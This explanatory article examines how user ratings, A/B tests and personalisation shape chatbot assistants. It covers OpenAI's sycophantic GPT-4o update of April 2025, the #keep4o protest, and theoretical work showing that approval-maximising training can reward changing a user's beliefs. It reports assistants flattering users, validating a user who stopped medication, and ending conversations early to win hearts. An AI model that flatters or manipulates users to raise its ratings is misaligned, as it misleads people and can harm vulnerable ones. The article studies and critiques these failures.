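# Long-term effects of chatbot engagement: how user feedback and personalisation change assistants and their users

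## How an assistant learns from its users, and over what time

Chatbot assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI keep changing after their release, partly because of their users. Developers collect users' ratings, replies and return visits, train new versions on some of this data, and use some of it to decide which version to release. Many assistants also store details about each user and tailor their answers to that person. In turn, people who talk to an assistant every day may pick up opinions and habits from it, and their idea of a good answer may change. When these changes affect their later ratings, the two influences form a feedback loop.

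A user's rating arrives seconds after a response, but dependence on an assistant, or a change in what someone wants from it, can take weeks or months to develop. By then the developer may have trained on the early ratings. "Assistant" here includes both general-purpose assistants and companion and character chatbots, which play a friend or a fictional persona.

### From raw text to an assistant

An assistant starts out as a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer has the model repeatedly guess the next word in an enormous quantity of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the example of an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's early guesses are close to random. Training gradually adjusts its weights, the many numbers that determine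 its output, until "right", "around" and "back" become likely continuations.

This stage produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts a large base model from Meta with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model that has gone through the later stages of training gives only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

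*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard recipe for those later stages. A team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. The team then fine-tuned a base model, GPT-3, to imitate these example answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

Next the contractors ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Such a predictor is a reward model. It reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The usual method turns the gap between two scores into a probability: if responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

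$$P(\text{a person prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The score therefore predicts approval, and the truth of an answer affects it only as far as the raters noticed and cared whether it was true.

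The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes responses to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the assistant's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Contractors preferred the finished model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. To check that this preference wasn't limited to the contractors who had supplied the training data, Ouyang and colleagues also tested the model with contractors who had supplied none, and they preferred it at about the same rate. However, this second group were also paid raters who followed instructions and judged answers to other people's questions.

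### Three routes from user to assistant

The feedback used to train an assistant can come from its users instead of contractors, and this is the first way users change it. Some of this feedback is explicit, such as a thumbs-up, but much more is implicit, such as whether the user replies, comes back the next day, or leaves. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that a team at Meta trained on the heart emoji people can attach to a response from Meta AI. The model took up to ten turns of conversation as input and estimated the chance that the latest response would get a heart. The team then used this estimate in reinforcement learning, alongside two reward models for helpfulness and safety trained on annotators' judgements.

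Developers can also use the user's next message as feedback. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on ordinary conversations, and its grading instructions give the higher marks only for visible enthusiasm or satisfaction. "Okay, next question" counts as neutral unless the response itself was clearly good or bad. Developers can also train on conversations that nobody has rated. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out, but excludes business customers' data by default.

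In the second route, the developer uses people's behaviour to choose between versions of a model, without changing the weights. In an A/B test, the developer gives a new version to a randomly chosen group of users, keeps another group on the current version, and compares how the two groups behave. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be chance was probably caused by the new version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company runs small A/B tests before it updates ChatGPT and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. Users in such a test don't directly affect any model's training, but they help decide which model everyone else will be using next month.

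Developers often judge these tests by engagement, meaning how often and how much people use the assistant. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes tuning Meta's chat characters through a series of seven-day tests, measures engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of periods in the week in which a user was active. If the periods are days, someone who chats on three days out of seven scores 3/7. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all. A related measure, retention, is the share of users who come back after a given time. Han and colleagues counted people as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14 after their first day.

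The third route is personalisation, in which the assistant adapts its responses to one person using stored memories, a profile or past conversations, usually without retraining. Conversations in ChatGPT's Temporary Chat, by contrast, neither use memories nor create them. The stored material can include guesses about the person's tastes as well as facts. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that reads each follow-up message for signs of satisfaction or complaint, converts them into a number between −1 and 1, and uses it to update a stored record of that user's preferences. If the topic has changed, the system gives the number less weight, because the new message then carries little information about the previous answer.

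Personalisation reaches fewer people than the other two routes. A stored memory changes the assistant for one person, perhaps within minutes, while a rating used in training or a week of heavy use during an A/B test helps to change it for other users.

### Why developers want user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, describe several advantages of training assistants on user feedback. The feedback is free, so it could allow continuous training without paying contractors to label data. They add that satisfied users use the product more, which benefits the business, and that individual feedback lets an assistant fit individual needs.

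Users may also be better judges of a response than contractors. A contractor can judge whether a recipe or a piece of code looks right, but the person who asked for it can try it. Han and colleagues argue that annotators who follow written guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities. In OpenAI's experience, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Users attach a heart to only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages, but hearts are informative at scale. Han and colleagues assembled a million training examples, a tenth of them with hearts. Across ten versions of Meta's model, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users, so the team could predict before release whether people would react more warmly. In an A/B test, an assistant trained with a strong emphasis on hearts received 28% more of them than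 the baseline model, a rise from roughly 10 to 13 per 10,000 messages.

The same experiment shows that hearts are an incomplete measure of quality. The helpfulness score fell by 16% in the version with the strongest emphasis on hearts, and by 4% in a milder version that received 9.7% more hearts. People tend to leave a heart as they sign off, so farewells had received many hearts in the training data. In the stronger version, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and some conversations ended before the user had finished.

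Another weakness of explicit ratings is that few people give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of a coding assistant rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, over nine weeks. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), users rated under 2% of reports. Clicks on links were far more common, and people who clicked were more likely to return than people who gave a thumbs-up. People who do rate are self-selected and often satisfied. In the data behind *Who's in Charge?* (2026), about three quarters of the thumbs ratings that Claude users gave in October and November 2024 were positive. Because ratings are scarce, developers have good reason to use replies, clicks and return visits, which almost everyone produces, but these signals are further from what users deliberately say about quality.

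The responses people approve of are mostly the ones that benefit them. When the two differ, training on approval can make an assistant sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with, praises or validates a user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. Lambert treats sycophancy as a bias in the preference data that starts with people and that instructions to raters often fail to cover. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update days after releasing it because the update was sycophantic.

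### Seconds, a week, months

| What happens | When it shows | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| A thumbs-up or a heart | Seconds | This user liked this response |
| A reply | Minutes | The user wanted to go on |
| An A/B test | About a week | People use one version more than another |
| A return visit (retention) | One to two weeks | The user came back, for whatever reason |
| A habit, dependence or a change in what the user wants | Weeks to months | Little, unless someone follows the same people over time |

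In Meta's character project, Nie and colleagues counted a conversation as continuing if the user replied within ten minutes. The best guide to how long the slowest effects take is the length of the studies that look for them. The controlled trials reviewed in *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lasted three to twelve weeks.

Fast signals can partly stand in for slow outcomes. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. One more heart per ten messages went with 8% better odds of returning. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% better odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% worse odds. These are correlations, and people who already like a product may both praise it and come back. The team also warned that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than hearts.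 Even a perfect forecast of retention would not show whether people return out of satisfaction or dependence.

An A/B test measures a week of use. If the new version does better, everyone gets it, which leaves no comparison group for detecting an effect that takes two months to appear. New versions also come out faster than slow effects appear; OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year.

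Williams and colleagues similarly point out that users may give good ratings to advice that harms them later. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current reinforcement learning for language models accounts only for immediate preferences, although people's goals shift over months of use. They also show why elapsed time matters, even when the amount of text is similar. A user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in a single conversation may be exploring a subject, whereas ten mentions spread over ten weekly conversations may be a sign of something more serious.

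### The loop and its two halves

In one half of the loop, the assistant changes what the user believes, does, feels or asks for. In the other, the user changes the assistant by any of the three routes. Each of the following cases involves one half or both, and the distinction matters when weighing the evidence. For example, a trial in which people grow attached to a chatbot does not show that their attachment affected its training, and a training experiment on simulated ratings involves no real person who could change.

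An invented example shows how one conversation could feed both personalisation and training. Ines, a nurse who wants to open a café, asks an assistant in her first week of using it to look over her budget. It praises the plan, and she gives it a thumbs-up and writes back within two minutes. The assistant stores that she is opening a café and likes encouragement, and its answers to her are a little warmer from the next conversation on. Her rating also joins many thousands of others in a pool of training data.

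By week five the developer has trained a new version on that pool and is running a seven-day A/B test. Ines is randomly assigned to the test group. The new version is more encouraging with everybody, and she opens the app on six days that week, up from four. Enough other people also use it more often that the developer releases it. So far, the influence has been mainly from users to the assistant.

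Over the next month, Ines starts asking the assistant about decisions she used to discuss with her sister, who once managed a restaurant and always asked about the rent. In week twelve, the assistant brings up the rent. Ines would have found this useful at the start, but now it strikes her as unsupportive. She gives it a thumbs-down, and her rating is added to the data for the next round of training. The assistant has changed one of the people whose judgement is used to train it.

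The same steps could have gone well. An assistant that taught Ines to read a cash-flow forecast would also have changed her ratings, and she might have started giving lower ratings to sloppy budgets she once accepted. The developer would take a while to tell the two cases apart from its figures, because in both Ines rates, replies, comes back in her second week and uses the app more during the test. To learn about the sister, someone would have to ask Ines, and ask her again some months later.

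## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, most people who used ChatGPT were using GPT-4o. OpenAI had released the model in May 2024 and kept it as the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is an unusually well-documented case of user feedback making a public assistant worse. OpenAI published two accounts of it within a week of the rollback, and many of its employees later spoke to reporters.

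### Four days

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. The company expected users to notice little difference, and its release notes contained few details. Sam Altman, its chief executive, posted on X that the model now had better "intelligence and personality".

Over the weekend, users filled social media with examples of the new personality, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected more alarming replies. When a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT told them it was proud of them for speaking their truth. People post the replies that shock them, so these examples don't show how common such answers were.

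OpenAI's staff monitored usage and feedback over the same two days, and by Sunday they had decided that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. This took effect immediately because it didn't require changing the model's weights. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

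The rollback removed the flattery that everyone had noticed but left a milder form in place, because the previous version was also sycophantic. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the April update was known internally as HH and that OpenAI replaced it with GG, the version from late March. OpenAI told the public that GG was more balanced, but Altman had complained on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company did not want to go back further because it would have lost the gains in mathematics, science and coding that came with GG.

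### What went wrong in training

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 2 May. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believed that the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

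A simple model shows how changes that are harmless one at a time can do this. Suppose the training algorithm scores each response with a weighted average of two signals:

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of the total that goes to predicted ratings. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its own.) If $w$ is 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.74 to 0.58. If two separate changes each add 0.15 to $w$, the honest answer still leads with either one alone, by about 0.70 to 0.64. With both, $w$ reaches 0.5 and the flattering answer leads by 0.70 to 0.65. A modest change in the weighting can therefore reverse the direction in which training moves the model.

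OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not explain how memory or fresher data would have weakened the primary signal. Its only comments on memory were that stored details sometimes make sycophancy worse and that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Its employees also publicly stressed different causes. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer quoted by Georgetown Law, blamed the system message that the update had launched with. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, conceded that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH internally concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

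These explanations are compatible, since a bad system prompt can exaggerate a tendency that training has already produced. Training HH again without the thumbs signal and comparing the two models would directly measure how much each contributed. OpenAI has not published such a comparison, and Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had released no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside to verify them. It is hard to doubt that the ratings contributed, since OpenAI volunteered this despite having reason to play it down, but how much they contributed remains unknown.

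### The sentence about time

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week, described the cause differently. OpenAI wrote that it had focused on short-term feedback and "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ...".

This could mean that users tire of flattery. A compliment that is pleasant once is irritating by the fortieth answer, so ratings of single answers will overstate how much people like a model that compliments them every time. It could also mean that people change as they use the assistant, for instance by coming to rely on its approval or bringing it more personal problems. OpenAI did not say which it meant. It left the sentence out of its 2 May account, but remarked there that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

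HH fits the idea that users tire of flattery. Users objected to it within two days, which is too soon for most dependence to develop. OpenAI could have caught the problem before release by testing the model's answers for flattery, without months of data. Slower changes in users might have mattered with GG, which people had been using since March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of whom had used it for many hours a day through that spring and summer. Cases gathered by reporters cannot establish how many of those crises a less agreeable model would have prevented.

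### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI runs several kinds of checks on a new model before release. Offline evaluations use fixed sets of prompts to test areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and HH did well on them. Safety evaluations can block a launch, but they focused on misuse by malicious users and on high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model imitates the user, but had not yet made that work part of the release process.

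OpenAI had written a rule against sycophancy into the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, without a way to check whether a new model followed the rule. A test would not have been hard to find, since Anthropic, a competitor, had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

Experienced staff also talk to each new model and judge how it feels, a step that OpenAI informally calls a vibe check. The two main sources disagree about how clearly staff identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, that some were more worried about a change in tone, and that some thought the model felt "slightly off". Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that members of the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. According to three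 employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If those employees remember correctly, OpenAI had a specific warning before it released the update, and its public account understated it.

Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests of these on some of ChatGPT's users. Four employees said that users liked HH's answers best and that more of them returned every day. OpenAI released HH because of these results, despite the testers' doubts, and wrote a week later that this had been the wrong call.

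Users in the A/B test liked HH, and the public backlash three days later need not contradict that result, although OpenAI has not published figures from either group. An A/B test compares averages over everyone in it, including people who rarely notice a model's tone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's "most vocal users", and a few thousand annoyed people can post many complaints on a social network without noticeably changing an average. Most users might have gone on enjoying HH.

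Averages can hide harm in the same way. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A test group of 100,000 would include about 150 such people. Even if a new version increased use by all of them from four active days a week to seven, the group's average would rise by less than 0.005 days, and this would appear on the dashboard as an improvement.

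OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early. Volunteers are more likely than typical users to speak up, which might have helped in this case.

### Can A/B testing select for flattery without any training on ratings?

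HH was trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users before anyone A/B tested it. Given enough time, though, A/B tests alone would arguably push an assistant in the same direction.

A developer changes an assistant often, and almost any change has side effects on the rest of its behaviour. The developer keeps only the versions that do well in A/B tests. Those tests are likely to measure retention and engagement, because it is much harder to measure whether people got what they needed. A version can raise retention by being more useful. It can also do so by agreeing with people, ending each answer with a question, hiding its ignorance so that nobody tries a competitor, or encouraging users to treat it as a friend, and any of these may be easier than making the model smarter. So even if the changes were random, a process similar to natural selection would favour whatever keeps people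 coming back, without anyone at the company intending it.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose a company tests five candidate models whose return rates vary at random around an average. The best of the five will be about 1.16 standard deviations above that average. If flattery and return rate have a correlation of 0.5 across the candidates, the winner will typically be 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than the average candidate. Over five rounds, each starting from the last winner and with the same spread, this adds up to 2.9 standard deviations. That is a large shift, but it requires five releases and a fairly high correlation. Choosing one model out of five also gives a developer only about 2.3 bits of information, whereas reinforcement learning scores an enormous number of individual responses. Someone who accepts the argument can therefore still think that A/B tests have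 so far shaped assistants much less than training has.

The reporting on HH supports the part about selection. Several candidates passed the other checks, and OpenAI chose the one with the highest daily return rate over the objections of staff who disliked its character. Return rates had been gaining importance at OpenAI for two years by then. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues asked why it would matter how often people used ChatGPT when the company began tracking this in early 2023.

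But OpenAI attributes the flattery to training, and a single release cannot show what selection would have done without that training. Evidence is missing about the losing candidates, which employees described as having slightly different recipes. If all of them had learned from the thumbs data and were about as sycophantic as HH, the A/B test merely failed to stop an existing problem. If HH was the most sycophantic, the test favored it, perhaps because of its sycophancy. OpenAI could settle this by running a sycophancy evaluation on the old candidates.

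GG is perhaps more worrying for anyone who accepts the argument. HH's flattery was so absurd that public ridicule led OpenAI to roll it back in four days. GG was also sycophantic enough for Altman to complain about it, but OpenAI released it in March, did not roll it back, and returned to it after withdrawing HH. Complaints can act as a last check on flattery, but they will be less effective when the flattery is skilful.

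### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Most users lost access to the old model at the same time. Within hours people were protesting under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, and about 13% described depending on it for work, such as a creative business built around the model's particular style. Some posts did both. Many users were also angry that OpenAI had given them no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all belonging to people who cared enough to post in public, so the percentages cannot be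 applied to ChatGPT's users in general.

This attachment limits what a developer can do in practice. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that once many people are attached to a model, changing it for safety becomes politically or commercially difficult, so regulation of its behaviour should come before the attachment spreads. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, and treats the protest as grief rather than a sober judgement about lost abilities. Lai's findings suggest that this last claim is too sweeping, because people whose work depends on a tool have an ordinary reason to object when it disappears overnight, whether or not they are attached to it.

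The constraint did not stop OpenAI from tightening safety while GPT-4o was still available. In September Turley confirmed that ChatGPT might switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model partway through, whichever model the user had picked. Wu records that a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" in November and hoped it would die soon. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. This time it did not back down, although Small (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people had signed a petition. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own replacements. By then OpenAI also faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that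 named GPT-4o.

The protest bought the model about six more months, and it also changed the models that came next. OpenAI wrote that what it heard from GPT-4o's defenders "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gained improvements to personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It justified the retirement partly by the fact that these were now in place, and partly by the small number of people still using GPT-4o, 0.1% of users on a given day. (That share looks smaller than it should if it includes everyone on the free plan, who could not choose the model.)

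This case comes close to a complete feedback loop between users and assistant. People grew attached to an assistant over many months, their attachment turned into feedback, and the feedback changed the assistant for everyone. But the change came from a product decision by OpenAI's managers, who had read the complaints, rather than through any of the three usual routes. The attachment also can't have come from HH, which was available for only a few days. People were defending a model they had known for over a year, and it is not clear how much of what they valued was flattery and how much was warmth, a writing style, or habit.

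### What OpenAI measures now

OpenAI set out its goals for ChatGPT in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), three days before it launched GPT-5. It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in ChatGPT often meant the product had worked. It said it had changed how it used feedback since the April update and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

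In the same statement, OpenAI said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. HH had beaten the other candidates on daily return. Usefulness is one reason to come back, but people had also returned more often to the April update, which OpenAI itself judged to be a worse model.

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", which according to Quartz is the middle of the company's three levels of urgency. Turley told employees that they faced the greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries based this account on interviews with four employees who had access to the company's Slack.

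On Monday 1 December Altman raised the alert one level to "code red". The Associated Press (2025) listed speed, reliability and personalisation among its aims. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman's memo asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and that side projects such as the video generator Sora were to pause for eight weeks. According to the article, these signals include one-click feedback, the kind of data that had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. The article also reports that training on this data had significantly increased the number of daily users shown on OpenAI's internal dashboards, and that Altman believed the company had since dealt with the worst of the side effects.

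They quote only a few words from the memo, and "user signals" could cover many things, including signs that an answer failed. OpenAI could use thumbs data more heavily and still avoid another HH if its sycophancy evaluations now work and can block a release. Still, the company withdrew an update in April partly because of such data, and in December it was looking to the same kind of data for growth. By then it had a better test for the most visible side effect but, as far as its public statements show, no established measure of the slower ones.

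In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Advertising gives a company a new reason to want more use, but OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) includes the pledge "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC suggested a cynical reading, in which the company would optimise for retention instead. The pledge allows this, because a company can try to make people return more often without increasing the total time they spend. Someone who chats for ten minutes every day spends 70 minutes a week with ChatGPT and counts as active on seven days, while someone who spends two hours on a tax return on Sunday counts as active on one.

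ChatGPT missed an internal target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). By December 2026 OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion, though that figure may count some people more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. OpenAI has also begun to publish data on how individual use changes over months, which show that six months after signing up, people send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for nearly twice as many kinds of work, as reported in TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026).

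OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presents this kind of growth as people deepening their use, and the wider range of tasks suggests that many keep finding new uses for the assistant. But a person who had come to need ChatGPT's opinion before every decision would also send more messages about more subjects. To tell these two patterns apart, OpenAI would need to know the share of people who leave having done what they came for, a measure it described in August 2025.

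## Why maximising approval can reward changing the user

An assistant can earn more approval by giving better answers, or by changing its users so that they think more highly of the answers it already gives. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out when the best-scoring strategy includes changing the user. Their paper is theoretical, with invented examples and no data from real people. It can show what a training objective would reward if users changed in certain ways, but not whether users do change in those ways or whether an assistant would learn to take advantage of it.

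### A reward that depends on a state of mind

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process. At each step, a system observes the state of the world and takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the system receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. The reward function, which gives the reward for each step, never changes. If the rewards represent what a user wants, using a fixed reward function means assuming that the user will always want the same things.

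Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- $S$, the possible states of the world
- $\Theta$, the possible states of mind of the user
- $A$, the actions open to the system
- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of mind, given the current ones and the system's action
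- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, a separate reward function for each state of mind $\theta$

A user's state of mind includes anything that affects how they judge the system, such as preferences, beliefs and mood. The system's action $a_t$ helps determine the user's next state of mind $\theta_{t+1}$, so the system can change how the user judges its later actions.

The definition doesn't specify which version of the user should judge each step. Sometimes this doesn't matter, because every version would choose the same policy. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every state of mind the user could reach.

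Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could get around this by finding the user's true preferences, separate from their moods and mistakes. That would take either a perfect model of human bias to correct people's feedback, or feedback from a perfectly informed and impartial user. They therefore treat a person's reward function as whatever the best available technique would learn from that person today.

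### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows him the theories, he is a believer at the next step. If it leaves him alone, he is his ordinary self. Bob judges the two actions very differently in his two states of mind:

| | Leave him alone | Show him theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | +10 | −100 |
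| Believing Bob | −100 | +100 |

(The paper's discussion of Bob mentions only the −100 for the first exposure and the +100 for later ones. The other two values come from a mathematically identical example in its appendix.)

Suppose that Bob rates each action as it happens and the system maximises the sum of his ratings. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(a_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(a_{H-1})$$

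Here $H$ is the horizon, and each term is Bob's rating of one action, given his state of mind at that step. The state of the world is omitted because it never changes in this example. Leaving Bob alone throughout gives a total of $10H$. Showing him theories at every step gives $-100$ at the first step, when ordinary Bob does the rating, and $100$ at each of the remaining $H-1$ steps, for a total of $100H - 200$. This exceeds $10H$ when $H$ is greater than about 2.2, so influencing Bob gives the higher total when the horizon is three steps or more.

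| Horizon | Leave Bob alone | Show theories, rated as they happen | Show theories, judged by Bob's initial preferences | Show theories, judged by Bob's final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Bob's ratings are honest throughout. By the tenth step he really does want more conspiracy theories, and a developer looking at his feedback would see one bad rating followed by nine excellent ones.

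A stronger objection from ordinary Bob would only delay this. If he rated the first exposure at −1,000, influence would become worthwhile at 13 steps instead of three. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two states of mind, no randomness and no way back to the original state. If the user's long-run average rating is higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, changing the user is optimal for every sufficiently long horizon, because the continuing gain eventually outweighs the one-time initial loss.

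Carroll and colleagues argue that Bob's contentment and the higher score, 800 rather than 100, justify what the system did only if the two Bobs' ratings are on the same scale and the right way to assess a stretch of someone's life is to add up its moments. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Letting ordinary Bob lower his rating until influencing him no longer gave the higher score wouldn't help, because believing Bob could raise his in response, and the two could go on adjusting their ratings without end.

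In another of their examples, influencing the user is harder to defend because he prefers to be left alone both before and after the change. In his original state, he gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. After the change, he gives 25 and 20. The preference is five points each time, but over ten steps constant influence earns 180 points and leaving him alone earns 50, because the changed user gives higher marks for everything. This example may be closer than Bob's to what could happen with chatbots. Someone who has grown attached to an assistant might rate all of its answers generously while still wishing that it flattered them less.

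The closest match to real-time reward in chatbot training would be collecting a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every message and training the assistant to maximise the total over a whole conversation. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they did not know this to be common practice. The standard method scores one response at a time, which is a horizon of one if each response counts as a step, and at that horizon the best policy does not influence Bob. A single rating at the end of a conversation would be more dangerous. Only the final Bob would give the rating, so influencing him would score higher even with one step, by 100 to 10.

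### Judging by initial preferences

An obvious remedy is to judge every step by Bob's initial preferences, $\theta_0$, which replace all his later ones in the formula. Ten steps of conspiracy theories then score −1,000, and the best policy is to leave him alone.

But this works only because Bob started out as his ordinary self. Suppose he was already a believer when the developer learned his preferences. Showing him theories for ten steps now scores 1,000 and leaving him alone scores −1,000. If he lost interest on his own at step four, the highest-scoring policy would be to draw him back in, because his judgement at step four doesn't count. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again from time to time would not necessarily solve the problem, since if he were still a believer he would ask for more theories.

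They also describe a therapy chatbot whose developer learns what a user called Charlie wants, then trains the chatbot to satisfy those wants over many conversations. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Personalisation carries a similar risk even without training. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a personalised assistant aims to satisfy the preferences it currently infers. The assistant that noted in Ines's first week that she likes encouragement could keep encouraging her after she no longer needs it.

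Judging an assistant by the user's initial preferences does not even guarantee that the user stays the same. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. By his initial preferences, an assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there. As a poet, he would rate every step at −10, but only his younger self's ratings would count.

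### Longer and shorter horizons

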